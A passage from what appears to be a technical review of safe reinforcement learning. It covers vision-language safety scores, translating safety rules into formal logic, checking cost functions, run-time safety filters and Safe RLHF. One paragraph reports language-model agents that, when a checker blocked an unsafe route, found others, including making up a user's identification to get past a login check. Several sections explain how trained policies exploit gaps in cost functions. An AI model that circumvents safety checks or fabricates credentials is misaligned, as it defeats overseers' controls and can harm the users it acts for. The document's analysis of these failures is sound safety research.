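- confidence κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A typical frame from the racing track might have an average similarity of 0.27 to the safe captions and 0.25 to the danger captions. The safe score is then 0.635, the danger score is 0.625, the margin is 0.02 and κ is 0.76.

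The policy never receives the image. It drives on ordinary sensor readings, and CLIP affects only its training, in two places:

new reward = r + 0.1 · κ · (safe score)

change in λ follows (J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

The first part of the second line is the usual Lagrangian update. The added part contains the average danger score over the latest epoch (c̄), a reference level (τ = 0.5), and a weight (η₂ = 0.01). The environment's own cost is unchanged.

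In the example, the bonus is 0.048 per step, or about 48 over an episode of 1,000 steps, which is large compared with the 10 earned for reaching a goal on that track. The bonus is also a poor guide to safety because κ measures how far apart the two similarities are, not which is larger. A frame that clearly matched the danger captions would earn almost the same bonus as one that clearly matched the safe captions.

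### The June results

The main test was a Safety-Gymnasium racing track with barriers and a cost budget of 25. Averaged over five seeds, VLM-Safe-RL had a cost of 22.5 and a return (total reward) of 31.8, while the constrained algorithms without CLIP had almost no return. The paper also showed one episode in which the danger score rose several steps before the collision.

The second test used MetaDrive, a traffic simulator that assembles its own roads. Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget. On the Medium setting, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% with PPO-Lagrangian to 26% with VLM-Safe-RL. The rate did not clearly change on Easy or Hard. They attributed the drop on Medium to the fact that merging traffic is visible several steps before a collision, which gives CLIP time to signal the danger.

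One of June's own comparisons already cast doubt on this account. When they removed the danger score from the multiplier update but kept the reward bonus, the average cost on the racing track was 40.7 instead of 40.2. If the multiplier had been responding to the warnings, removing them should have changed the cost more.

### Why an epoch average can't carry a warning

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, explained in September why the multiplier term did so little. The multiplier settles when its update is zero on average:

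(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ) = 0, so J_C = d + η₂(τ − c̄)

The average danger score on the racing track was 0.624, which gives

J_C = 25 + 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.624) ≈ 24.999

The term therefore had the same effect as lowering the budget by about 0.001. A larger η₂ would lower it further, but a designer who wants a stricter budget can just enter a smaller number. The same is true if the average danger score rises in a straight line with cost. Writing c̄ = a + bJ_C and solving again gives

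J_C = (d + η₂(τ − a)) / (1 + η₂b)

which is still only a different budget.

Averaging discards the order of events, so a better vision-language model wouldn't fix this. Suppose a danger score is 0.6 on most steps of a 1,000-step episode and 0.9 on 20 of them. The average is 0.606 whether those 20 steps come just before a crash or just after it, so the multiplier changes by the same amount. The multiplier also changes only once per epoch, after 20,000 steps of driving. For the score to act as a warning during the approach to a hazard, it would have to be part of each step's cost.

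The training records match the derivation. Across 8,572 epochs from 189 runs, the added term never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and budget was typically about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated λ from the records without the term, it changed by at most 0.0004 in any run. The danger score itself barely varied. In recorded racing episodes, it never fell below 0.594, which is above the reference level of 0.5, even when the car was in no danger.

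### No rise before contact

Despite the averaging problem, the score for a single frame might still warn of a contact. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming recorded 180 racing episodes from cars trained with CLIP and 180 from cars trained without it. They calculated how often a step shortly before a contact had a higher danger score than a step with no contact coming. If the score carried no information, this would happen 50% of the time.

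For contacts up to 40 steps away (1.6 seconds), the figure was always between 20% and 46%. The danger score was usually lower before a contact than at other times. Counting the steps since the start of the episode worked better, at 51% to 61%, because contacts tend to come late. June's rising curve came from a single episode, and the pattern didn't hold across the larger sample.

### MetaDrive tested again

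The September paper also repeated the driving tests with 50 episodes per run instead of 20. MetaDrive normally places traffic at random after every reset, and a simulator that runs several episodes in a row keeps some of its state between them. Tetteh and Fleming therefore fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. The table gives catastrophe rates for PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP and for VLM-Safe-RL. The last column gives the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates in the September paper, in percentage points.

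| Setting | June, without → with CLIP | September, without → with CLIP | September interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym car | 7.5% → 5.0% | 13.2% → 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The improvement on Medium disappeared, a new one appeared on Hard, and on Easy the catastrophe rate more than doubled. Tetteh and Fleming haven't found the cause of the increase on Easy. The two tests also used different trained policies, so it isn't clear which change eliminated the improvement on Medium.

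The June paper's tests weren't on new roads either, although it described them as held-out. MetaDrive chooses a road by dividing the requested number by the size of its pool and taking the remainder. With a pool of 100, requests 10,000 to 10,019 produce roads 0 to 19, which are in the training pool. The June paper identified this problem and said a pool of 10,000 had fixed it, but with that pool the remainders are still 0 to 19. According to the September paper, every MetaDrive result so far comes from roads in the training pool, and the evaluation behind the 41% and 26% used a pool of 100, not 10,000.

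The Hard result is the best evidence for the method, since nine of ten seeds had a lower catastrophe rate with CLIP. The size of the reduction is uncertain, though, because when Tetteh and Fleming trained five more cars with the same settings, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%.

CLIP did not make the final epoch of training safer on Hard either. The average cost per episode was 43.8 with CLIP and 40.9 without it, both well over the budget of 25. On Easy, it was 52.2 with CLIP and 30.2 without. Training uses random actions and random traffic, so these costs may differ from the test results, but they show no safety benefit from CLIP during learning.

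### Cars that barely moved

An agent can also avoid collisions by hardly moving, which would result in no cost and a low return. On Hard, 28.6% of test episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

None of those inactive episodes can be a catastrophe. Excluding them gives a catastrophe rate of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without it, which shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 6. This correction is rough because most of the inactive episodes came from only two of the ten runs, but it suggests that inactivity could account for around half of the apparent improvement.

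The average return doesn't reveal the problem. It rose from −653 without CLIP to −468 with it, but this doesn't necessarily mean the car drove better, since a car that stood still and earned nothing would have a higher return than either.

The return of 31.8 that the June paper reported on the racing track came almost entirely from the CLIP bonus. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the same cars with the track's own reward, the cars earned 0.06. The June paper had compared a return that included the bonus with returns that didn't, which made VLM-Safe-RL look like the only method that both drove well and stayed within budget. In September, Tetteh and Fleming tested six methods for 1,000 episodes in total, and no car completed any of the track's seven stages.

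On this track, methods with lower costs mostly drove less. Plain PPO's cars travelled 5.7 units of distance with a cost of 342 per episode, while VLM-Safe-RL's travelled 2.3 units with a cost of 16. Distance doesn't fully explain the costs, which ranged from 16 to 39 among four methods that travelled about the same distance. But none of them could drive the track, so these differences are weak evidence of which is safer. The safety comparison also depends on the baseline's settings. VLM-Safe-RL had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 2.5% with matching settings and 18.3% with other settings.

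### What the score responds to

In October, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined what the CLIP score measures, using recordings of racing cars trained without CLIP so that the score couldn't have influenced the driving. Across 130 contacts, κ started to fall about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before impact. The frames therefore contain some information about an approaching contact, although September's test had found no rise.

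The fall may occur because CLIP detects the barrier, or just because the frame looks less like the scene in the captions, nearly all of which describe a car on a racetrack. A car that has turned sideways or is leaving the track no longer matches that scene well, even if no barrier is in view. Three sets of controls help to separate these explanations.

#### Matched geometry

Cars that are about to crash tend to be near barriers, so the fall in κ might only reflect distance. Tetteh and Fleming compared each moment before a contact with moments when the nearest barrier was at a similar distance and direction but no contact followed. They also tried matching on the time the car would need to reach a barrier ahead. The fall hardly changed, from 0.16 before matching to between 0.13 and 0.15 after it.

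They then divided the moments before contact by distance. The score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest barrier was far away and by 0.34, which could be chance, when it was near. The fall was largest when no barrier was in front of the car, although that figure comes from only eight episodes. A barrier detector should show the reverse pattern. They didn't formally test the differences between these groups, so this evidence is only suggestive.

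#### Negated and unrelated captions

The next control kept the recorded frames and changed only the words. The last column shows how much the average similarity changed shortly before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 |
| Negated safe captions | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 |
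| Absurd captions | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (could be chance) |
| Unrelated captions | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |
| Original danger captions | "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 (could be chance) |

In the frames before a crash, CLIP's match scores fell below their usual level by about the same amount for the original captions and their negated versions. They rose only for captions about something other than racing. If the scores measured safety, they should have risen for the negated captions.

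A score based on the average of all eight original captions, without distinguishing safety from danger, kept 73% of the effect. The distinction still contributes something, since the original grouping had the third-largest effect of the 70 ways to divide the captions into two equal groups. Simple image statistics also changed before contact. Edge detail in the frame changed about two thirds as much as the CLIP margin, and there was too little data to establish that the margin was better.

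#### Four cameras

For the third control, Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same simulated moments from the driver's seat, from a chase camera behind the car, and from two overhead positions. The fall was clear only from the driver's seat. In a task with buttons, though, it appeared in three of the four views, and in a task with flat hazards on the floor, it appeared only from overhead. They suspected the overhead view worked there because flat hazards are hard to see from the side, but making the hazards taller didn't significantly shift the advantage towards the robot's own view.

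In MetaDrive, CLIP scores an overhead image. Across 416 contacts, the score showed no detectable change at any point from 40 steps before contact to 10 steps after. A warning from CLIP is therefore unlikely to explain why the catastrophe rate fell on Hard in MetaDrive. Because the image is overhead, the result also undermines June's account of the failure on Easy, which was that a front-facing camera rarely shows a collision in time.

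#### Larger models

These controls apply to a small model and one set of captions. In that model's embeddings, a safe caption is on average as similar to a danger caption as to another safe caption, so the two scores can hardly differ. A larger version of CLIP separates the groups better, and its danger score for the same captions rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. The danger score from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, also rose before contact, though less reliably. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test whether the barrier in the images caused those increases. A stronger model might well provide a real warning, but researchers would need to run the same controls before relying on it.

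### A constant in place of the confidence score

If CLIP doesn't warn of collisions in MetaDrive, something else must have lowered the catastrophe rate on Hard. The multiplier term was negligible, which leaves the reward bonus. The October paper compared four versions of training, with 200 test episodes per seed:

| Training | Seeds | Catastrophe rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CLIP | 10 | 28.1% | 142 |
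| κ from the current frame | 10 | 19.2% | 103 |
| κ fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% | 91 |
| κ replayed from a different episode | 15 | 21.0% | 110 |

The cars did at least as well with a constant in place of κ as with the real score. Replayed scores, which varied realistically but were unrelated to the current frame, also gave a catastrophe rate below the baseline, although that difference could be chance. The gain therefore doesn't depend on κ reacting to what the car is doing.

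The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the constant and no CLIP is significant (p = 0.036), but it was about 11 percentage points, and the experiment was designed to reliably detect only differences of at least 13. The experiment detected no difference between the constant and the real score, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. Fixing κ also may not have removed all visual information. If the bonus followed the September formula, it was still multiplied by the safe score of the current frame. That probably matters little, since CLIP's scores vary so slightly. On the racing track, the danger score's standard deviation was only 1% of its average.

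Neither paper explains why an almost constant bonus would reduce catastrophes. One possibility is that the car receives about 0.05 at every step, however it drives. If an episode ends when the car arrives, a slow or stationary car collects the bonus for longer. That would fit the inactive episodes on Hard, but it wouldn't explain why catastrophes increased on Easy.

### Scoring imagined futures

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, use a vision-language model differently. Their method is offline and keeps a separate safety score for each moment instead of an epoch average. It has four steps:

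1. Well-trained agents drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the system records them.
2. The vision-language model Qwen-VL-8B looks at the front camera image and the car's speed for each recorded moment. It lists what it sees, then gives a safety score α between 0 and 1. The prompt sets 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.3 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian or cyclist in the lane.
3. A world model trains on the recordings to predict the next image, the reward, the cost and the safety score.
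4. The world model imagines driving for up to 16 steps, and the policy learns from these imagined trips. The vision-language model has no further part in training.

The safety score doesn't replace the cost. It controls how strongly the policy learns from reward, by giving each action the weight

(ε + (1 − ε)α) · exp(βA)

where A is the action's reward advantage, β sets how strongly advantages count, and ε is a minimum that keeps learning from stopping altogether. With ε = 0.1, the part in brackets is 1 on an empty highway and 0.37 at a red light, so the policy learns to pursue reward much less strongly at the red light.

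However, α applies the same factor to every action in a given state. Braking and accelerating at the red light both get 0.37, as Qu and colleagues' proof implies, so the score doesn't distinguish the safer action. The policy has to learn that from the ordinary cost, which a Lagrangian method enforces. This cost already combines collisions, time to collision, closeness to other vehicles and leaving the lane, so much of the early warning comes from a hand-written formula.

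#### Failures at the moment of collision

The safety score generally fell as the environment's cost rose, but it could stay high when the cost was above 0.9, meaning that a collision was imminent or already happening. Qu and colleagues give two reasons. The model is poor at recognising accidents in simulated images. Also, the skilled drivers in the recordings seldom caused crashes, so many of the recorded collisions were cars hitting them from behind, out of the front camera's view.

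Their remedy is a rule that caps the score at 0.4 whenever the environment's cost exceeds 0.9. On the prompt's scale, 0.4 is the score for a yellow light. The rule also relies on the hand-written cost to detect a collision, so at the most dangerous moments the vision-language model adds nothing to what the simulator already supplies.

#### Results

The clearest test of the safety score compares the full method with and without that score. Costs and driving scores (total reward) are per episode, and the arrival rate is the share of routes the car completed with the full method.

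| Task | Cost, without → with | Driving score, without → with | Arrival rate, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 21.6 → 18.8 | 283 → 272 | 20% |
| Lane merge | 2.6 → 2.5 | 79 → 147 | 26% |
| Left turn | 3.8 → 1.8 | 215 → 232 | 52% |
| Navigation | 46.4 → 42.1 | 603 → 492 | 1% |
| Right turn | 3.7 → 2.8 | 61 → 113 | 19% |
| Roundabout | 4.1 → 3.7 | 104 → 110 | 8% |

Cost fell on all six tasks and the driving score rose on four of them, but most of the cost reductions were small compared with the variation in the results. The largest relative reduction was on left turns, where the average cost started at 3.8 with a standard deviation of 3.2. Cost also stayed well above Qu and colleagues' limit of 10 on the four-lane road and in navigation.

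The arrival rates make the lower costs harder to interpret, because an episode ends if the car leaves the road, and a car that fails early has less time to accumulate cost. Conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that ignores cost, completed 60% of right turns with a cost of 2.0, while VLM-SAFE completed 19% with a cost of 2.8. On the four-lane road, Conservative Q-learning completed 59% and VLM-SAFE 20%, but Conservative Q-learning had a higher cost, at 24.4.

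When Qu and colleagues raised the number of other vehicles on the four-lane road from 50 to 150, VLM-SAFE's driving score fell by 48%, compared with 59% for FOSP, an earlier method that also combines a world model with a safety constraint. This is evidence of more robust driving, but for the denser traffic they report only driving scores and arrival rates, not the cost.

None of these comparisons includes a constant safety score. The bracketed factor is never above 1, so including it reduces the weight on reward while the penalty for cost stays the same. A fixed factor of 0.7, set without a vision-language model, would also favour caution and could lower the cost. Replacing α with its average, as Tetteh and Fleming did with κ, would show how much of VLM-SAFE's improvement depends on the model's visual input.

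## Checking that a cost function means what it should

Tetteh and Fleming's caption tests showed that a score can change before a crash without measuring danger. Cost code can also mislead a designer. For example, if a delivery robot has to drive slowly near people, the formal rule might not match what the designer meant. If the rule is right, the code might still fail to detect a person standing behind a trolley. Even if the code detects everyone, the trained robot might speed past people when that earns enough reward. These errors need separate checks. E2CFD's human reviewer can catch a wrong rule, and PROCO's test on recorded samples can catch code that misses violations, but neither shows that a trained policy is safe.

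### From a sentence to a formula

Temporal logic, the notation that Alshiekh and colleagues use for their shields, can express rules like this one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) uses three of its operators. G again means "always". F a means that a is true now or at some later step, and a U b means that a stays true until b becomes true.

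Take the rule "When a person is within 2 metres, drive slowly". Let *near* mean that a person is within 2 metres, and *slow* mean that the robot's speed is below 0.5 metres per second. The translation is

G(near → slow)

The cost function follows directly. It is 1 at any step where *near* is true and *slow* is false, and 0 otherwise. A plausible mistranslation reverses the arrow:

G(slow → near)

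This formula is also valid and uses the same two conditions, but it forbids something else:

| Person within 2 m | Robot slow | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Yes | No | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |

A robot that always drives at full speed never breaks the reversed rule, so an agent trained on that cost would learn not to slow down. Another mistranslation, G(near → F slow), lets the robot pass a person at full speed as long as it slows down eventually.

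Formulas can also look different but mean the same thing. For example, ¬F(near ∧ ¬slow) is another way to write the correct rule. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) therefore counts a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences of states satisfy it and a reference formula, and uses the program Spot to check this. That works for a benchmark, but a designer who already had a correct reference formula wouldn't need the translation.

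### How accurately language models translate

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, because a verifier that uses a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan. Their survey cites *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or painting floor tiles, into PDDL, a language for planning programs. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were correct. A PDDL program could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the task's definitions didn't include.

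Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on 60 of its problems, and Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested four on 300. These are first attempts, without repair:

| Model | Source | Correct translations |
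|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | Zuo and colleagues | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vaccarino and colleagues | 98.8% of answerable problems |

The word "answerable" is necessary because the benchmark has errors. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the floor-tile problems, 3,086 in all, had faulty descriptions, which gave the robot's name in place of its position and reversed the directions between tiles. Models that translated these descriptions faithfully got no credit. These problems make up about a fifth of the test set, so they could explain only part of GPT-4o's low score.

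The survey's range is therefore out of date for the best models, but high scores on Planetarium don't show that they can translate safety rules. The benchmark covers only starting states and goals in three toy settings, and its descriptions come from templates. Rosa and colleagues also tried tasks with durations and quantities, which many safety rules need. After repair, 98% of GPT-5.5's translations passed every automatic check, but only 7% had the same structure as the reference. A translation can be right without matching the reference's structure, so the real error rate is somewhere between 2% and 93%.

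Evidence on temporal logic is more mixed. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts per model at each requirement. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and concluded that general-purpose models are becoming useful assistants for this work. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. Its system wrote valid formulas 93.7% of the time and correct ones 27.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 13% to 15% right with five examples in the prompt. Those three models are old, and the two papers also used different tasks and grading, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from better models.

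Small models that run on a robot's own computer are still weak at this. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a grammar check and relevant examples raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10% to 93%, and its share of correct ones from 7% to 39%. But the share that were valid but wrong also rose, from about 3% to 54%, so most of the remaining errors would have gone unnoticed instead of stopping the program, as most would have before.

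### Finding a wrong translation

Running the translation catches few errors. When Vaccarino and colleagues sorted 1,495 wrong specifications from logic, planning and constraint problems, 82% had run normally. Asking the model several times and comparing the answers doesn't help much. On one set of 500 logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong about 23% of the time, but its answers differed between three attempts on only seven problems.

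A language model that reviews the translation can make things worse. In the same study, self-review and rewriting broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, more than it fixed. Rosa and colleagues also checked a GPT-4.1-mini reviewer's verdicts on 24 translations and agreed with 13 of them, hardly better than chance. A stronger reviewer would probably do better, but they didn't audit one.

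Fixed checks broke fewer correct specifications. Vaccarino and colleagues built a system that looks for specific faults, such as a description that mentions five objects when the specification declares four. It accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite has fewer faults. The system broke 1.3% of correct specifications and raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over the first attempt. It mainly fails to catch missing constraints, because a specification without one often runs without errors. This is a serious gap for safety rules, since a rule that leaves out pillars has this fault.

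People who can't read a formula can still check it by looking at examples of what it allows. Few designers would approve the reversed rule after seeing that it permits a robot to drive fast next to a person. If two formulas differ in meaning, one of them allows some sequence of states that the other forbids, so there is always an example that exposes the error, but someone has to think of it.

Safety standards are another source of rules. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, had a language model draft a rule from an industrial standard for machine safety. The model works only at the design stage, engineers have to verify the result, and ordinary code then enforces it. A robot may continue only if its distance d from a person satisfies

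d ≥ v · T + 1.5 · b

where v is the greatest speed at which the two can approach each other, T is the delay before the robot reacts, and b is its braking distance.

The formula leaves out the person's movement while the robot brakes, so the distance it gives can be too short. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot reacts after 0.1 seconds, then brakes for 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. The formula requires a gap of 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.56 metres. However, the gap shrinks by 0.26 metres during the delay. During braking, the robot covers another 0.2 metres and the person covers 0.64, so the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop in time. The extra half of the braking distance in the formula adds only 0.1 metres, which doesn't make up for the 0.64 metres the person walks.

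### Whether the code detects violations

Even a correct formula needs each of its terms connected to the right sensor reading. *GinSign* (2025) measured this separately from logical structure. An earlier translation system, Lang2LTL, got the structure right every time in three settings. When each term also had to refer to the right object or signal, its accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. In the robot's rule, *near* might refer to the closest obstacle of any kind, and the robot would then move slowly along every wall.

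Boundary tests check for errors near the point where the cost should change. For the 2-metre rule, an engineer would place a person at 1.9 and 2.1 metres, in front of the robot and behind it, alone and beside somebody else, in full view and half hidden. The tests should use the robot's sensor readings, not exact positions from a simulator. If a reading can be 0.1 metres too high, a person at 1.95 metres may appear to be at 2.05, so the code needs a threshold of 2.1 metres to catch every violation. These tests take little effort and are safe to run with a stationary robot.

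Random samples can reveal errors that the engineer didn't think of, but they can't rule out rare ones. If the code misses a fraction p of violations, the chance that it catches all of n independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A cost function that misses 3% of violations has about a 5% chance of catching every violation in 100 unsafe samples. A perfect score on 100 such samples is fairly strong evidence against a miss rate above 3%, but a rate slightly below that is still plausible. In general, after a perfect score on n unsafe samples, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the code misses fewer than one violation in 1,000 takes about 3,000 unsafe samples with no misses.

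The samples also have to be independent. If all 100 came from two slips by the delivery robot, they would amount to little more than two samples, and two successes can't rule out a miss rate of 75%. The code must be final before the test. PROCO's language model revises its function against the same samples, so the final score partly measures how well the function fits those samples. A fair estimate would need new ones.

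Even thousands of independent samples can't show whether the code detects children if none of the samples includes a child.

### How training exploits a cost's errors

Training also changes which dangers the code has to detect. Suppose a building has 100 risky shortcuts, and the cost function flags 97 of them. A robot that picks shortcuts at random incurs a cost on 97% of its risky trips. After training, it has learned to avoid the flagged shortcuts, but the other three still save time and incur no cost, so it uses them whenever it can. The same code that missed 3% of the robot's risky trips now misses all of them.

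Training makes any behaviour more common if it earns reward without cost, including violations that the cost function misses. The robot can learn these violations without knowing that the cost is wrong. More training or a larger penalty usually makes the problem worse, because both push the policy away from the dangers that the cost function detects. A false alarm instead makes the robot avoid the flagged place, so it stops collecting data that could reveal the mistake.

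The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a 2026 measurement of something similar in language-model agents that carry out transactions for users. A checker blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others, for example by making up a user's identification to get past a login check. The agents were looking for other routes, not training against the checker, so this doesn't directly measure reinforcement learning on a faulty cost. It is also a single study, which Dantas and colleagues want to see replicated. But it shows that the share of unsafe actions a check catches can be a poor guide to how safe the outcome is.

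Training on a checker's verdict can distort the specification too. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that a model can weaken a goal or drop a constraint and still produce a problem that a planner can solve. Its experiments therefore use a second checker, not used in training, to compare each result with a reference. The same approach would work for a cost function. After training, people or a separate set of sensors could label the states the robot visits, and the designer could compare those labels with the cost. Samples from before training can't replace these labels, because the trained robot may rarely visit the states they cover.

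### Testing a policy that keeps changing

A policy test has to use the true cost, because the policy may exploit errors in the cost used for training. The statistics are the same as for the code, but the target is usually much stricter. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. If the delivery robot's trips take ten minutes each, that is 208 days of driving around the clock. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 episodes.

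A finished policy can be tested this way in a simulator, though the result depends on how realistic the simulator is. Even this is impractical during learning, because each update produces a new policy. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the Point and Car robots drove for 30 episodes between updates. Thirty episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 10%. Testing each of the 333 policies for 30,000 episodes would take ten million episodes, a thousand times as many as the training.

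Adding up clean episodes from different policies doesn't show that the latest policy is safe. If all 10,000 training episodes were clean, the average violation rate over training was probably below 3 in 10,000. But the latest policy contributed only 30 of those episodes, and it could be much more dangerous than the average. Small updates don't help much either. With the trust region of 0.01 from the earlier CPO example, a new policy can still choose differently on about 7% of steps, or 70 steps in an episode of 1,000, and one different step can be enough to hit somebody.

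Testing therefore can't show that an agent is safe throughout learning. A safety filter avoids part of this problem because it stays the same while the policy changes. If it blocks every unsafe action, it does so for all 333 policies.

### Enforcing a translated rule at run time

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a filter of this kind for robots that take safety instructions in ordinary language, such as "do not go beneath tables" or "move slowly near the sofa". It has three parts:

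1. GPT-4o fills in a template with the type of rule, the object, a minimum distance and maximum speeds. If the instruction is unclear, it asks the user.
2. Two image-recognition models find the object in the camera picture, and a depth sensor places it on a map.
3. Before each action, the filter simulates possible movements and checks whether the robot could still obey all the rules.

The template makes translation easier because it has no arrow to reverse. GPT-4o filled it in correctly on 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification on the other eight. The attempts covered only 12 instructions, each tried five times, so they are weak evidence of how often it would misread a new one. The template can't express a rule about order, such as "do not visit the lava before visiting the water".

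The filter computes this score:

V = max over action sequences of [ min over steps of l(xₖ) ]

Here l is the safety margin in state xₖ, such as the distance to a forbidden area, and a margin of zero or less is a violation. The score is like the reachability value that FISOR learns, with the sign reversed, but the filter estimates it again at every step. To do this, it samples 50 action sequences and refines them twice. If the planner's action keeps the score above 0.25, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the first action of the safest sequence found. The simulation only needs to look a short way ahead, because a robot moving at the top speed of 1.5 metres per second can stop in half a second.

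Feng and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes and gardens, with five trials per instruction. The baseline filter prevented collisions but ignored the instructions. The last column gives the highest violation rate plausible at 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent.

| Type of instruction | Trials | Obeyed, full system | Obeyed, collision filter only | Plausible violation rate, full system |
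|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area | 20 | 100% | 25% | 14% |
| Don't go beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 80% | 11% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| Move slowly near an object | 30 | 93% | 17% | 20% |
| Several rules at once | 15 | 93% | 33% | 28% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 100% | 0% | 26% |

The system clearly works much better than a filter that ignores language, but there were too few trials to establish a low violation rate. Some of the safety came from robots getting stuck. With vague warnings such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot obeyed every time but reached its goal in only 60% of trials. A physical robot tested in a cluttered office correctly avoided driving under a standing desk.

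The simulations assumed perfect sensors and surroundings that didn't move. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee of lasting safety, because it samples only some movements and covers only a short time ahead. The filter also assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts. If the cameras miss an object or the robot loses track of its position, the filter enforces the rule in the wrong place.

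The filter wasn't tested with an agent that was still learning. The robot followed a conventional route planner that also received the forbidden areas, so it would rarely propose crossing them. A learning agent would propose many more unsafe actions, especially early on. The filter could block these from the first episode, without needing a violation to learn from. But if the cameras regularly failed to recognise dark rugs, an agent that saved time by crossing rugs could learn to cross the dark ones.

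## Constraints when the learner is itself a large pretrained model

A language model starts reinforcement learning with abilities from pretraining, some of them harmful, instead of acting at random. Developers can still treat its training as a constrained Markov decision process in which the prompt is the starting state, the response is the episode, and the cost is a single score for the finished response.

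### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to score highly on it. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

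The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harm rankings and labels train a cost model C. For two responses a and b, the cost model assumes

P(a is more harmful than b) = σ(C(a) − C(b))

where σ is the logistic function. The labels fix the zero point, so harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at most zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead:

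maximise E[R]  subject to  E[C] ≤ d

They enforced this with a Lagrange multiplier, as PPO-Lagrangian does for robots.

A limit on the average cost is weak here because harmless responses have negative costs, which can cancel the positive costs of harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +6, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is seriously harmful.

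Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model far weaker than current ones. They ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that drew harmful responses and added them to the training data. On an evaluation set focused largely on safety, harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Some of this improvement must have come from the new prompts and labels, so it is unclear how much came from the multiplier. They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, no fixed weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did.

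Constraint violations during training matter less for a language model than for a robot. The model's harmful responses usually stay on the developer's computers, although crowdworkers have to read some of them.

### A fixed penalty and what its guarantee covers

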